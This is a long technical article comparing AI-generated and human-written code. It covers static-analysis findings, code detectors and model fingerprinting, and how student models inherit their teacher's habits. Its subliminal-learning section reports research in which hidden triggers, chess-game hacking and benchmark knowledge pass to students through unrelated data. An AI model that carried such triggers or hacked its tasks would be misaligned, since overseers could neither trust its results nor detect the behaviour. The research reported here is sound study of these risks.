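These figures give a rough idea of how much of the gap is due to names. Human and DeepSeek Python differ by 0.75 bits with names and by 0.20 bits without them, so names account for roughly three quarters of that gap. No such share exists for GPT-3.5, because its varied names hid a structure that was more regular than the human one. Improta and colleagues conclude from this analysis that naming is the larger component and that a structural difference remains. (Their closing summary calls the regularity "structural rather than lexical", which doesn't fit their own measurements.)

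GPT-3.5's unusual names may be partly due to its prompts. DeepSeek and Qwen received the original signature (the function's name and parameters) along with the docstring. The GPT-3.5 code came from an older dataset, and the description of its prompts mentions only the docstring. GPT-3.5's Python function names average 17.6 characters, compared with 13.7 for the human names and 13.8 for Qwen's. If GPT-3.5 had to invent names that the other models could copy, some of the variety in its names reflects the prompt rather than the model.

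The researchers also tested each n-gram model on the other authors' code:

| Language | Perplexity of human code, model trained on human code | Perplexity of human code, models trained on generated code | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 33 | 88–89 | 1.4 |
| Java | 20 | 45–55 | 1.2–1.5 |
| C | 24 | 96–143 | 2.0–2.5 |

The last column is an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the opposite direction, from human code to generated code, the divergence was much smaller, as in the snake_case example. But the experiment probably exaggerates this asymmetry, because the n-gram models for generated code were trained on only about half as much text, and human functions contain many names from repositories that the generators never saw.

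Low perplexity does not necessarily mean that code is similar. An n-gram model trained on GPT-3.5's Python had a perplexity of 38.3 on other code by GPT-3.5, but only 30.6 on DeepSeek's code. DeepSeek's code is so regular that even an n-gram model trained on another generator's code predicts it easily. When the researchers averaged the divergences in both directions and grouped the code sources by similarity, the human code was separate from all the models' code in every language.

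### How much of the gap is missing context?

The docstrings in this experiment average about 25 tokens in Python and Java and 39 in C. A docstring rarely mentions helper functions in other files, the project's way of reporting errors or the private fields of a class. The human authors had this information and the models usually did not, so part of the measured gap reflects missing context rather than how the models write code.

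The human Python code triggered 202,259 Pylint warnings for using another object's protected members, whose names begin with an underscore by convention. GPT-3.5's code triggered about 7,000. A likely reason is that a generator can hardly use a project's internal fields without information about them.

Missing context may also explain the most common warning about the models' Python, which is for unused function arguments. There were about 27,000 of these warnings in the human code, 33,000 in GPT-3.5's, 112,000 in DeepSeek's and 213,000 in Qwen's. DeepSeek and Qwen were given a signature listing each function's arguments, but the docstring often didn't explain what they were for. A human author might pass such an argument on to a helper function.

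Functions written by GPT-3.5 differ from human-written ones even when there is little context to miss, so missing context is not the whole explanation. In *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code*, first released in 2024 and later extended to newer models, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues limited the Python functions they used to those that depend on nothing else in their module, because older models often returned placeholders for the others. They trained classifiers to separate human from generated code by structural measures such as the share of comments. They scored the classifiers by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier ranks a random generated sample as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC reached 0.96 for functions by GPT-3.5. For the three other models tested, including gpt-oss, it was between 0.68 and 0.83 for functions and whole classes.

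A cleaner test would be to give one generator the same docstring twice, once alone and once with the repository. Code that agents write inside live repositories is closer to the second condition, but it has no human-written counterpart for comparison.

### Defects, vulnerabilities and the reversal in C

Improta and colleagues checked all the code with static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns without running the code. A warning does not prove that there is a bug. Neither the human-written code nor the generated code was better overall. The analysers gave warnings about ordinary defects in 55% of the human Python functions and 39% of GPT-3.5's. In Java, they did so for 34% of the human functions, 27% of Qwen's and 70% of DeepSeek's.

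The kinds of defect differ more consistently. Human-written Java functions most often drew warnings for tangled control flow, as one would expect in old code that has grown to handle many cases. Generated functions more often contained leftover debugging print statements or unused parameters and fields.

Security warnings depend heavily on the language:

| Functions with a security warning | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek | Qwen |
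|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Python, the largest excess over the human code was in command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert their own command into one the program runs. The analyser flagged it 13,419 times in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 times in the human code. In Java, DeepSeek's code triggered about 30,000 warnings for writing sensitive information to logs, eight times as many as the human code.

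In C, the order reverses for the most serious warnings. Human code had 13,565 of them, compared with 11,491 in DeepSeek's code, 6,580 in Qwen's and 5,941 in gpt-oss-20b's. Most of the difference comes from the models' code having fewer buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. But DeepSeek's and gpt-oss-20b's code had more race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events) and more command injection than human code. Qwen's low count is partly an artefact, because 16% of its C answers were empty or did not parse, so the analyser could not find faults in them.

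Length explains much of the reversal. The human C functions are more than twice as long as the generated ones, so there are more places for a buffer to overflow. Multiplying the mean function length by the number of functions gives a rough line count for humans and each model. By that estimate, human C has about 1.8 serious warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss-20b, 1.9 for Qwen and 5.8 for DeepSeek, so only gpt-oss-20b still has a lower rate than humans. In Python and Java, the models had more security warnings in less code, so the same adjustment widens the gap between them and humans.

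Improta and colleagues controlled for size themselves, but to test whether the more complex functions within one author's code have more defects. Complex functions do have more warnings, but mostly because they are longer. In human-written Java, the rank correlation between branching and the number of warnings was 0.49, and it fell to 0.13 once the researchers held length constant. For security warnings, no measure of structure or predictability had a correlation stronger than 0.21 for any author in any language.

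A small link between predictability and defects remains after the control. In human code, less predictable functions have slightly more defects (correlations of 0.05 to 0.06). But in Python written by DeepSeek and Qwen, more predictable functions have more defects (−0.18 and −0.14), because these models' most predictable output is boilerplate with recurring faults. A developer who selected DeepSeek's training samples by low perplexity could end up favouring the faulty ones.

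### Claude Opus 4.8 on the problem cases

Improta and colleagues turned the worst cases into a benchmark, CQBench, with 27,346 tasks. A task qualified if at least two of the three models had written substantial answers that each had three or more warnings and shared a type of defect or vulnerability. The researchers then gave 600 of the tasks, 200 per language, to Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026.

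| Human / Opus 4.8 | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's mean function length, as a share of human length | 98.7% | 94.9% | 78.7% |
| Tasks with a defect warning | 62.0% / 63.0% | 57.5% / 64.5% | 72.0% / 68.5% |
| Tasks with a security warning | 15.5% / 28.0% | 12.5% / 16.0% | 40.0% / 46.5% |
| Tasks with a serious security warning | 1.5% / 7.5% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 15.0% / 14.0% |

Opus wrote functions of nearly human length in Python and Java, and its code had almost as many defect warnings in total (933 against 947 for the human code). Its prompt, too, contained only the docstring and the signature, so a lack of context does not by itself force a model to write short functions. But Opus may have come close to human length because it remembers some of the original functions, which are public. The selection rule also excluded tasks on which the older models had written almost nothing,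 so these 600 tasks may lead to longer answers than the full collection would.

The security gap shrank but did not disappear. Across all 600 tasks, 30.2% of Opus's answers and 22.7% of the human functions had a security warning. The difference is clear in Python, borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. The comparison is somewhat biased against Opus, because the researchers chose tasks on which models had done badly but did not select the human code this way. Still, the extra warnings are of familiar types, with 26 command injections in Python against 8 in the human code, and 18 race conditions in C against 9.

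### Human code from another source

The measured differences depend as much on the choice of human code as on the choice of model. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, collected 117 human answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and 411 programs generated by nine open-weight models, covering 31 security-sensitive tasks such as storing passwords and handling file uploads. Here the *generated* code was longer, averaging 50 lines against 14 for the human answers. It also handled errors more often, in 31% of samples compared with about 8% of the human answers.

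The models also scored higher than humans on security, averaging 0.40 against 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards safe patterns. In password-storage tasks, every model sample used a strong hashing function, compared with 17% of the human answers. The models did worse mainly where a complete program needs a value that the user should supply. In the relevant tasks, 36% of their programs contained a hardcoded password-like secret, while none of the human answers did.

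These findings are compatible with those of Improta and colleagues. Stack Overflow answers are fragments for readers who already have the rest of the program, and many popular answers are old. Functions in mature repositories have often accumulated years of special cases. The code a model writes when asked for "a single complete code solution" falls between the two. Statements such as "models write shorter code" or "models write less secure code" therefore need to specify which human code is being compared.

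### Fingerprints of individual generators

Generators also differ. DeepSeek-Coder simplifies the most. Its C functions average 7 lines, compared with 14.5 for gpt-oss-20b. When Improta and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 2,000 of the Python and Java tasks that GPT-3.5 had already done, it wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5 in both languages. Rahman and colleagues found that the size and direction of the differences from human code vary by model. The ratio of comments to code was among the three most useful features in seven of their eight classifiers, but its weight varied by a factor of about 20.

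A *fingerprint* is a stable pattern that distinguishes one generator's output from the others'. *Code Fingerprints* studies these patterns in 91,804 solutions to the same programming puzzles by ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, in four languages. ChatGPT's programs were the longest and varied the most in length, while Qwen's were the shortest. Claude tended to use long, descriptive names. DeepSeek and Qwen used more snake_case in Java, where the convention is camelCase. ChatGPT commented the least, and put more of its comments at the end of a line of code.

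To identify which model wrote a program, the researchers first convert the program into a list of numbers with a pre-trained code model. A second network estimates the part that all solutions to the same puzzle share. Subtracting that part leaves a remainder that should reflect the author more than the task. A classifier using the remainder named the right model 92.7% of the time for code without comments and 98.4% for code with them, compared with 25% for random guessing. The subtraction helped only slightly, raising accuracy in Java from 92.7% to 93.2%. The shared part alone did no better than chance in Java.

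Solutions to harder puzzles were often easier to attribute than solutions to easy ones, probably because an easy puzzle has a standard solution that every model writes. An inherited habit that appears only in long or difficult programs won't show up in a comparison of ten-line exercises.

Attribution gets harder with more models, especially related ones. Rashidi's classifier picked the right model out of seven for 48% of samples, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common model. It mostly confused models from the same family. *CoDet-M4* (Orel, Azizov and Nakov, 2025), a larger study, found the same pattern. The main confusion there was between CodeQwen1.5 and Nxcode, a fine-tuned version of it.

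### The rewriting test

A model can also reveal machine-written code by rewriting it. Ye, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code*, noticed that models change generated code less than they change human code. They turned this into a test with four steps:

1. Remove the comments and blank lines from the code.
2. Ask a model to explain the code and then write its own version.
3. Repeat this several times.
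4. Measure how similar the new versions are to the original, on average.

If a program's rewrites are, on average, very similar to the original, a model probably wrote the original. The rewriting model moves any program towards its own habits, and a program by a similar model is already close to them, so it changes less.

Detectors for ordinary text measure how probable each token is under a language model. This works poorly for code, because more than 70% of code tokens are nearly determined by the tokens before them. In Python, for example, a colon follows `def` and a function's name and parameters, regardless of who writes the code. On programming-contest problems, Ye and colleagues' rewriting method reached an average AUC of about 0.80 with eight rewrites per program, while the best token-based method reached 0.67. The rewriting method did best when CodeLlama rewrote its own code (0.88)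 and was weaker on code by GPT-4 (0.75 to 0.81, depending on the rewriter). The human programs were longer than the generated ones, but the method also worked on programs of similar length.

The test depends heavily on names. When Ye and colleagues replaced half of the names in generated programs with labels such as `var_1`, detection fell to chance. The rewriting models restored meaningful names, so the new versions no longer resembled the altered originals. Names also made up most of the gap between DeepSeek and human code in the n-gram measurements.

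The same tendency affects rewriting pipelines such as SwallowCode. The rewriter will change human code most where that code is least like its own, so the rewriter is most likely to remove unusual but legitimate human habits.

### What a classifier's accuracy proves

The success of a detector sets a minimum for the difference between two sources. The relevant measure is the *total variation distance*. If $p_i$ is the probability of program $i$ in human code and $q_i$ its probability in generated code, then

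$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \max_A \,\bigl(P(A) - Q(A)\bigr),$$

where $A$ is any set of programs, and $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the shares of human and generated code that fall into it. The distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same program.

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of human and generated programs, and a classifier calls everything in $A$ human. It is right about a share $P(A)$ of the human programs and a share $1 - Q(A)$ of the generated ones, so its accuracy is

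$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - Q(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(P(A) - Q(A)\bigr) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}.$$

Rearranging gives $\mathrm{TV} \ge 2a - 1$. An accuracy of 90% on new samples therefore implies a distance of at least 0.8.

Orel and colleagues provide a nearly balanced dataset of 252,886 human and 246,581 generated programs in Python, Java and C++, all without comments. Their best classifier labelled 98.65% of programs correctly, which implies a distance of at least 0.97 between human and generated code. Some of that distance comes from the choice of tasks. In the test set, 92% of the samples from the group of puzzle sites around LeetCode are generated, while most samples from GitHub and the contest site Codeforces are human. Someone who knew only where each program came from could label about 80% of them correctly. But even on the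 GitHub samples alone, the classifier's accuracy averaged over the two classes was 98.35%, so the distance there is still at least 0.97.

A classifier's accuracy shows only the minimum difference between generated and human-written code, because a poor classifier can miss a large difference. GPT-4o, given one example and asked to judge programs from the same dataset, was right only 42% of the time.

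Even a distance close to 1 doesn't mean that the difference matters. If a generator ended every file with an extra space and no human ever did, the distance would be 1, but the programs would run the same. Small preferences also add up over a whole program. In the earlier example, 60% of human names and 90% of generated names are snake_case, a distance of 0.3. The best possible guess at whether a human or the generator wrote the code is right 65% of the time from a single name. With ten independent names and the same preference, it is right 88% of the time.

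### Unbalanced samples

The derivation assumes equal numbers of human and generated programs. If one class is larger, a classifier can reach high accuracy by favouring it. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of human programs and the share of generated programs that the classifier gets right. These two shares are the terms in the derivation, so the bound holds for balanced accuracy whatever the class sizes.

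Rashidi's test shows that human and model code clearly differ, but its headline accuracy doesn't show by how much. The classifier was right 93% of the time on 528 samples, 78% of which came from models. The formula needs balanced accuracy, so putting 93% straight into it gives a minimum distance of 0.86 that the data don't support. If the roughly 37 misclassified samples were all human-written, the balanced accuracy is 84% and the distance is at least 0.68. If they were all generated, the balanced accuracy is 95.5% and the distance is at least 0.91.

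*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports a more extreme case, in which the task was to identify whether code came from a human or from one of ten model families. One classifier reached 88.4% accuracy because it labeled almost every sample human, and 88.4% of the samples were. Its macro F1, a score that gives each of the 11 classes equal weight, was only 0.086 out of 1. Penalizing mistakes on rare classes more heavily in training lowered accuracy to 78.7% but raised macro F1 to 0.345, and the resulting classifier was far better at telling models apart.

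### Where detectors fail

A detector learns whatever separates generated from human-written code in its training data, and much of that is specific to certain models, languages or websites. Rahman and colleagues attribute the poor transfer between generators to comments, which matter more for detecting some models than others. A detector that relies on one model's heavy commenting will miss code from a model that comments sparingly. When they deleted the comments from classes written by gpt-oss, the AUC of the gpt-oss classifier fell from 0.81 to 0.49, while their other seven classifiers did no worse.

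Changing the programming language has a similar effect. When trained only on C, Go and Java, the classifier in *Code Fingerprints* was right 69.7% of the time on Python code without comments and 93.5% of the time on Python code with them, because a model's English style changes less between programming languages than its code does. The human-or-machine detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* was trained on contest-style programs, 91% of them in Python. Its macro F1 fell from 0.993 on similar programs to 0.845 on a test with new languages and kinds of code, and it wrongly flagged 24% of the human samples as machine-written.

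Orel and colleagues found that classifiers were much less accurate at detecting generated code in short snippets and beginners' exercises than in whole functions. On the shorter samples, their best classifier was right 72.8% of the time, but 69% of the samples were generated, and its balanced accuracy was only 57%. On the exercises, which came from MBPP, its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Very short programs may simply lack the clues that the classifier had learned, so this result does not show that human and generated exercises are alike.

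Results on new generators can look better than they are. The same classifier recognised 87% of 126 programs as generated, and the models that wrote them were mostly new to it. But this test contained no human code, so a detector that labelled every program as generated would have scored 100%.

Code written partly by a human and partly by a model is harder to classify, and it is common in rewritten training data such as SwallowCode and CodeEnhance. Orel and colleagues had models rewrite human programs or fill in gaps in them. Their classifier labelled only 65% of the results as generated, and it did worse the more human code remained. After further training with mixed code as a third class, it sorted programs into human, generated and mixed with 86% accuracy. Most of its errors were confusions between generated and mixed code.

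## How a model picks up patterns from its generator

A classifier can tell human code from generated code, but whether a student model copies its generator's distinctive patterns depends on how developers train it. In pre-training and fine-tuning, a student predicts best when it reproduces patterns as often as they appear in its training data, whatever their source.

### Why training reproduces frequencies

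Suppose a share $k$ of the training data comes from a generator and the rest from people. Pattern $i$ has probability $h_i$ in the human code and $g_i$ in the generated code, so its probability in the mixture is

$$m_i = (1-k)h_i + k g_i.$$

A model that gives pattern $i$ the probability $q_i$ has an average loss of

$$H(m,q) = -\sum_i m_i \log_2 q_i = H(m) + \mathrm{KL}(m:q).$$

The entropy $H(m)$ depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

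$$-\ln 2 \cdot \mathrm{KL}(m:q) = \sum_i m_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i} \le \sum_i (q_i - m_i) = 0.$$

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $q_i = m_i$ for every pattern, so the model with the lowest loss matches the mixture exactly.

Suppose 10% of human-written functions and 60% of the generator's are wrapped entirely in a block that catches every error. If developers train a model on an equal mix of the two, the model with the lowest expected loss will write such a block in $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 35\%$ of functions. Its expected loss on this choice is 0.93 bits per function, compared with 1.26 bits for a model that kept to the human rate of 10%. The loss does not depend on whether catching every error is a good idea.

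Developers use the same loss to train agents on a teacher's recorded sessions. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives it as the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$, where $y_t$ is the agent's next piece of reasoning and action, and $h_t$ is everything it has seen so far. An agent trained this way learns how often the teacher runs a test or opens another file at a given point.

The 35% figure applies to a model trained on both sources together. Many developers pre-train on mostly human code and then fine-tune on generated code alone. The model that best fits the fine-tuning data has the habit at a rate of 60%, and the human rate still affects the result only to the extent that training stops short of that best fit.

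Sampling can hide a learned habit, as it did with camelCase in the earlier example. If the model always picks the likeliest option, the habit would appear only once the generated share exceeded 80%, and then it would appear every time. A small change in the training mixture can therefore make a habit seem new when the model had already learned it.

Training on data from several generators dilutes the habits that only one of them has. If four generators each supply a quarter of the data, a habit unique to one has a quarter of the influence it would otherwise have, but a habit common to all four is not diluted. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on text from diverse generators helped preserve the variety of a model's output, though they did not test code.

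### When the context reveals the source

The preceding tokens, or context, often contain clues to who wrote the code. If a context $c$ has probability $h(c)$ in human code and $g(c)$ in generated code, the share of its occurrences that come from the generator is

$$k_c = \frac{k\,g(c)}{(1-k)\,h(c) + k\,g(c)}.$$

The best prediction in that context is a mixture with $k_c$ in place of $k$. Suppose that 90% of the generated functions and 20% of the human ones begin with a docstring, and that within each source the error-catching habit is equally common with and without one:

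| What the model has seen | Share from the generator | Rate of the habit in the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| A docstring | 82% | 51% |
| A function without a docstring | 11% | 16% |

The average over all functions is still 35%, but a single clue has made the two rates very different. Longer contexts contain more clues. Orel and colleagues' best classifier identified the source of more than 98% of programs, so a model with a few hundred lines of context could in principle keep the two sources almost completely separate. About 60% of the functions it wrote in an otherwise empty file with a tidy docstring would then catch every error, compared with about 10% of those it wrote deep inside an old repository.

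This could make short benchmark problems misleading in either direction. Their prompts often resemble generated training data, so they may bring out habits that the model drops in a real project. A developer who saw no bad habits in a real project could also find them in a new one. But a model may not learn to separate the two sources as well as a classifier built for that purpose, and a company's private code may resemble neither.

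Context may also explain why adding a little human code restored so much of CodeAlchemy's score on MBPP, the benchmark with irregular function names. Raising the human share from 0 to 5% can change the overall frequency of a habit by at most 5 percentage points, yet the score rose by almost 20 points. If names like MBPP's are common in human code and almost absent from the rewritten code, the model learns about such names mostly from that 5%. The sampling effect described above could also have contributed.

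### Removing bad patterns from the training data

If training reproduces frequencies, then deleting a pattern from the data should make it rarer in the output. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested this on a large scale, using human-written code from public repositories. (Three of the five researchers later made the comparison of human and generated functions in the previous section.)

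Researchers collected 4.4 million Python functions for training, each with a description and a signature. Semgrep, a static analyser, checked the functions against 686 rules and found at least one quality problem in 4.98% of them, such as a network request without a time limit or a file that the program never closes. Another 0.84% had syntax errors. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on the 4.2 million that had passed the check. Both copies and the original model then wrote their own versions of the same 551,641 functions.

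| | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on clean functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval score (pass@1) | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of functions with problems by almost two thirds but made no significant difference to the HumanEval score, so a benchmark that only runs tests would not have shown the improvement. The two fine-tuned copies started from the same model and differed almost only in their data, which makes the result good evidence that patterns in training code cause patterns in output. However, Semgrep was used for both the cleaning and the grading, so the result may not extend to faults that its rules don't cover.

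The total of 5.85% is close to the 4.98% in the training data, as the mixture calculation predicts, but the kinds of problem differ. Violations of good practice made up 53% of the problems in the training data and 25% in the output. Maintainability problems rose from about 20% to 65%, mainly because the model often left out the parentheses of a method call or wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing. Improta and colleagues rarely found either in the human code. A small model that falls short of the optimum adds errors of its own, so not every error in its output comes from the training data.

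Based on the reported totals and shares, cleaning reduced good-practice violations by about 75%, security problems by 45% and correctness problems by only about a third. The fine-tuning data no longer contained any problem that Semgrep could find, so those remaining in the model's code must come from pre-training or from the model's own mistakes. Some earlier habits are therefore likely to survive when developers clean only the last set of training data.

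### A student agent and its teacher

In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) looked for inheritance in how agents work instead of in the code they write. The study turns sessions from ten agents on SWE-bench tasks into sequences of actions, such as reading a file, editing or running a test, and merges sequences that often occur together into a shared vocabulary of procedures. The agents' procedures differ enough for a classifier to identify the agent in 85.7% of new sessions, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

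One of the ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned on sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Oderinwale measured how far apart agents are with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action frequencies:

| Pair of agents | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its student | 0.250 |
| Models of one family, across generations | 0.518 |
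| One model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

A *scaffold* is the program around a model that determines which tools and feedback the model gets. The student is about half as far from its teacher as the agents in other pairs are from each other. Creating a file and then immediately running a test is the pair of actions that most distinguishes both teacher and student from other agents. The teacher does this at 9.7 times the baseline rate and the student at 6.0 times.

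These figures are consistent with inheritance, but the ten agents don't include the Qwen model before fine-tuning. If that model already worked much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fine-tuning might have changed little. Running it on the same tasks would show how much of the resemblance came from fine-tuning.

The scaffold is another possible explanation, because teacher and student both ran in the same one, SWE-agent. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), an analysis of 143,209 sessions by 117 models, found that the choice of scaffold systematically changes how agents explore, edit and check code. In Oderinwale's own data, moving one model to another scaffold produces a divergence twice as large as the one between teacher and student. But sharing a scaffold is not enough to make agents this similar. Most of the Claude and GPT agents in the study also ran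 in SWE-agent, yet models of the same family were about 0.52 apart. However, agents from similar release periods tended to behave alike, and they may have used more similar versions of the scaffold.

The student's actions were also less varied than its teacher's. Their entropy was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. The mixture calculation doesn't predict this, since a student that matched its training data perfectly would be as varied as that data. The student may have trained only on successful sessions, which are probably more alike than the full set, or it may have run with a lower sampling temperature. Whatever the cause, this loss of variety could build up over repeated rounds of training.

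Successful student sessions shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns, and failed ones shared 19.3%. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher may help the student succeed, but such a small difference is weak evidence for this.

### Text students with known teachers

Studies of ordinary text include the comparisons that are missing from the agent case. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on responses from two different generators. A classifier could tell the two resulting models' writing apart 98.9% of the time. The difference can't come from pre-training, because both models had the same pre-training.

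*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired several base models with three teachers. Its method replaces every word of a response with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five of these labels. It then tests whether a student is closer to one candidate teacher than the usual distances between the candidates would predict. The students reproduced the characteristic sentence patterns of their own teacher, whichever base model they started from. The method named the right teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, it never named another model.

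They also tested public models that other developers had trained further after the original fine-tuning. Two parent models had been trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, and twelve descendants had been trained from these, ten of them without any new R1 text. The method traced all fourteen models to R1 and correctly found no link to R1 in the two base models from which the parents were trained. The comparison of Claude and Qwen lacks this check on base models.

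An inherited pattern can therefore survive later reinforcement learning, but it doesn't always. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can hide the original teacher from every method they tried. So a model may have trained on a teacher's output even if tests don't find that teacher's patterns in it.

### Subliminal learning

In all these cases the pattern is present in the training data, even if people would struggle to notice it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported something stranger, which they called *subliminal learning*: a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

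1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with code as well as numbers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favourite colour, had them complete Python code, and filtered out explicit mentions of the colour. Students became more inclined towards colours similar to the teacher's. Across all the traits and kinds of data in the study, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. For instance, a teacher told to like emerald could raise the student's preference for green more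 than for emerald. A test only for an exact copy of the teacher's trait can therefore miss the transfer.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments the effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same base model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. A simplified calculation shows why the base matters. Let the student start with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher have $\theta_0 + \delta$, with $\delta$ small. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the outputs respond to each parameter. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, a first step of size $\eta$ changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The inner product of this step with the direction towards the teacher is

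$$\delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To first order, imitating the teacher's numbers never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's. It usually moves them closer, which also shifts whatever else those parameters control toward the teacher's behavior. Models with different bases don't share a starting point, so the calculation doesn't cover them. It also doesn't give the size of the effect, and it applies only loosely when the teacher has the same parameters as the student but a different prompt.

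Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute than updating all the weights. LoRA leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction, so that $W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. The *rank* $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be, and $\alpha$ scales it. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, around 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights.

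The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as training, and in 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. Similarly, a docstring changed how often a model showed a coding habit it had learned.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) contradicts the claim that traits transfer only with LoRA. In its experiments, a trait transferred when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. But they created the trait by directly altering the teacher's internal activity, which may produce a stronger signal than a prompt does. Transfer from prompted teachers still seems fragile.

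More complicated traits can pass through unrelated data too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, report several cases, all with a shared base:

- *Letter counting:* A student trained on a good letter counter's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy. In a comparable run, a control student trained on the base model's answers to the same questions stayed at 26.6%.
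- *A hidden trigger:* A teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained on number sequences, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for male names.
- *Cheating at chess:* A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that hacked the game tried to hack it in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

The trigger and chess results came from training on the teacher's next-token probabilities, which carry far more information than the text it produced. Most developers who buy or download generated code have only the text. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small random neural network. The student partly learned the imitation from the teacher's probabilities, but learned only the answer format from sampled text.

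Reinforcement learning doesn't completely prevent this transfer either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge model with a favourite animal scored words or numbers that a student model had invented. The student's preferences moved towards that animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none with judges from another model family.

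Subliminal learning is probably a minor concern for the training sets described earlier. Phi-1 and CodeAlchemy's models, for example, had different bases from the generators that wrote their data. A model and its generator do share a base when developers train the model on its own output or on output from a fine-tuned copy of it. In that case, filtering out every visible trace of a bad habit might not be enough. Any student model can learn visible habits, such as naming and comment style, from the text, even without a shared base.

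The same channel could affect test scores. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, then trained students on number sequences from those teachers. Every student's GPQA score improved. Searching generated data for near-copies of benchmark problems, as the phi-1 and SwallowCode teams did, would not reveal this kind of leakage.

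### An experiment that would isolate inheritance

Comparing a teacher's student with one trained on human solutions, as the first section proposed, still leaves a gap. If the teacher's student has a new habit, the cause could be that particular teacher or something that most generated code has in common. A second generator separates the two. The full experiment would run as follows:

1. Collect programming tasks with human solutions, and have two unrelated generators, A and B, solve them too. Keep the tasks for which all three solutions pass the same tests.
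2. Before any training, list habits whose frequencies differ clearly between the three sets of solutions.
3. Fine-tune three copies of one base model, each on one set, with the same settings and several random seeds. Keep an untrained copy.
4. Give all four models new tasks, some in an empty file and some inside human repositories, and count the habits.

Suppose that a habit is rare in human code, and that A has it. The pattern of results would then point to its origin:

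| Student of A | Student of B | Student of human code | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the base | Same as the base | Same as the base | Generator A |
| More than the base | More than the base | Same as the base | Something common to both generators |
| More than the base | More than the base | More than the base | The tasks or the fine-tuning itself |
| Same as the base | Same as the base | Same as the base | No inheritance; any such habit predates fine-tuning |

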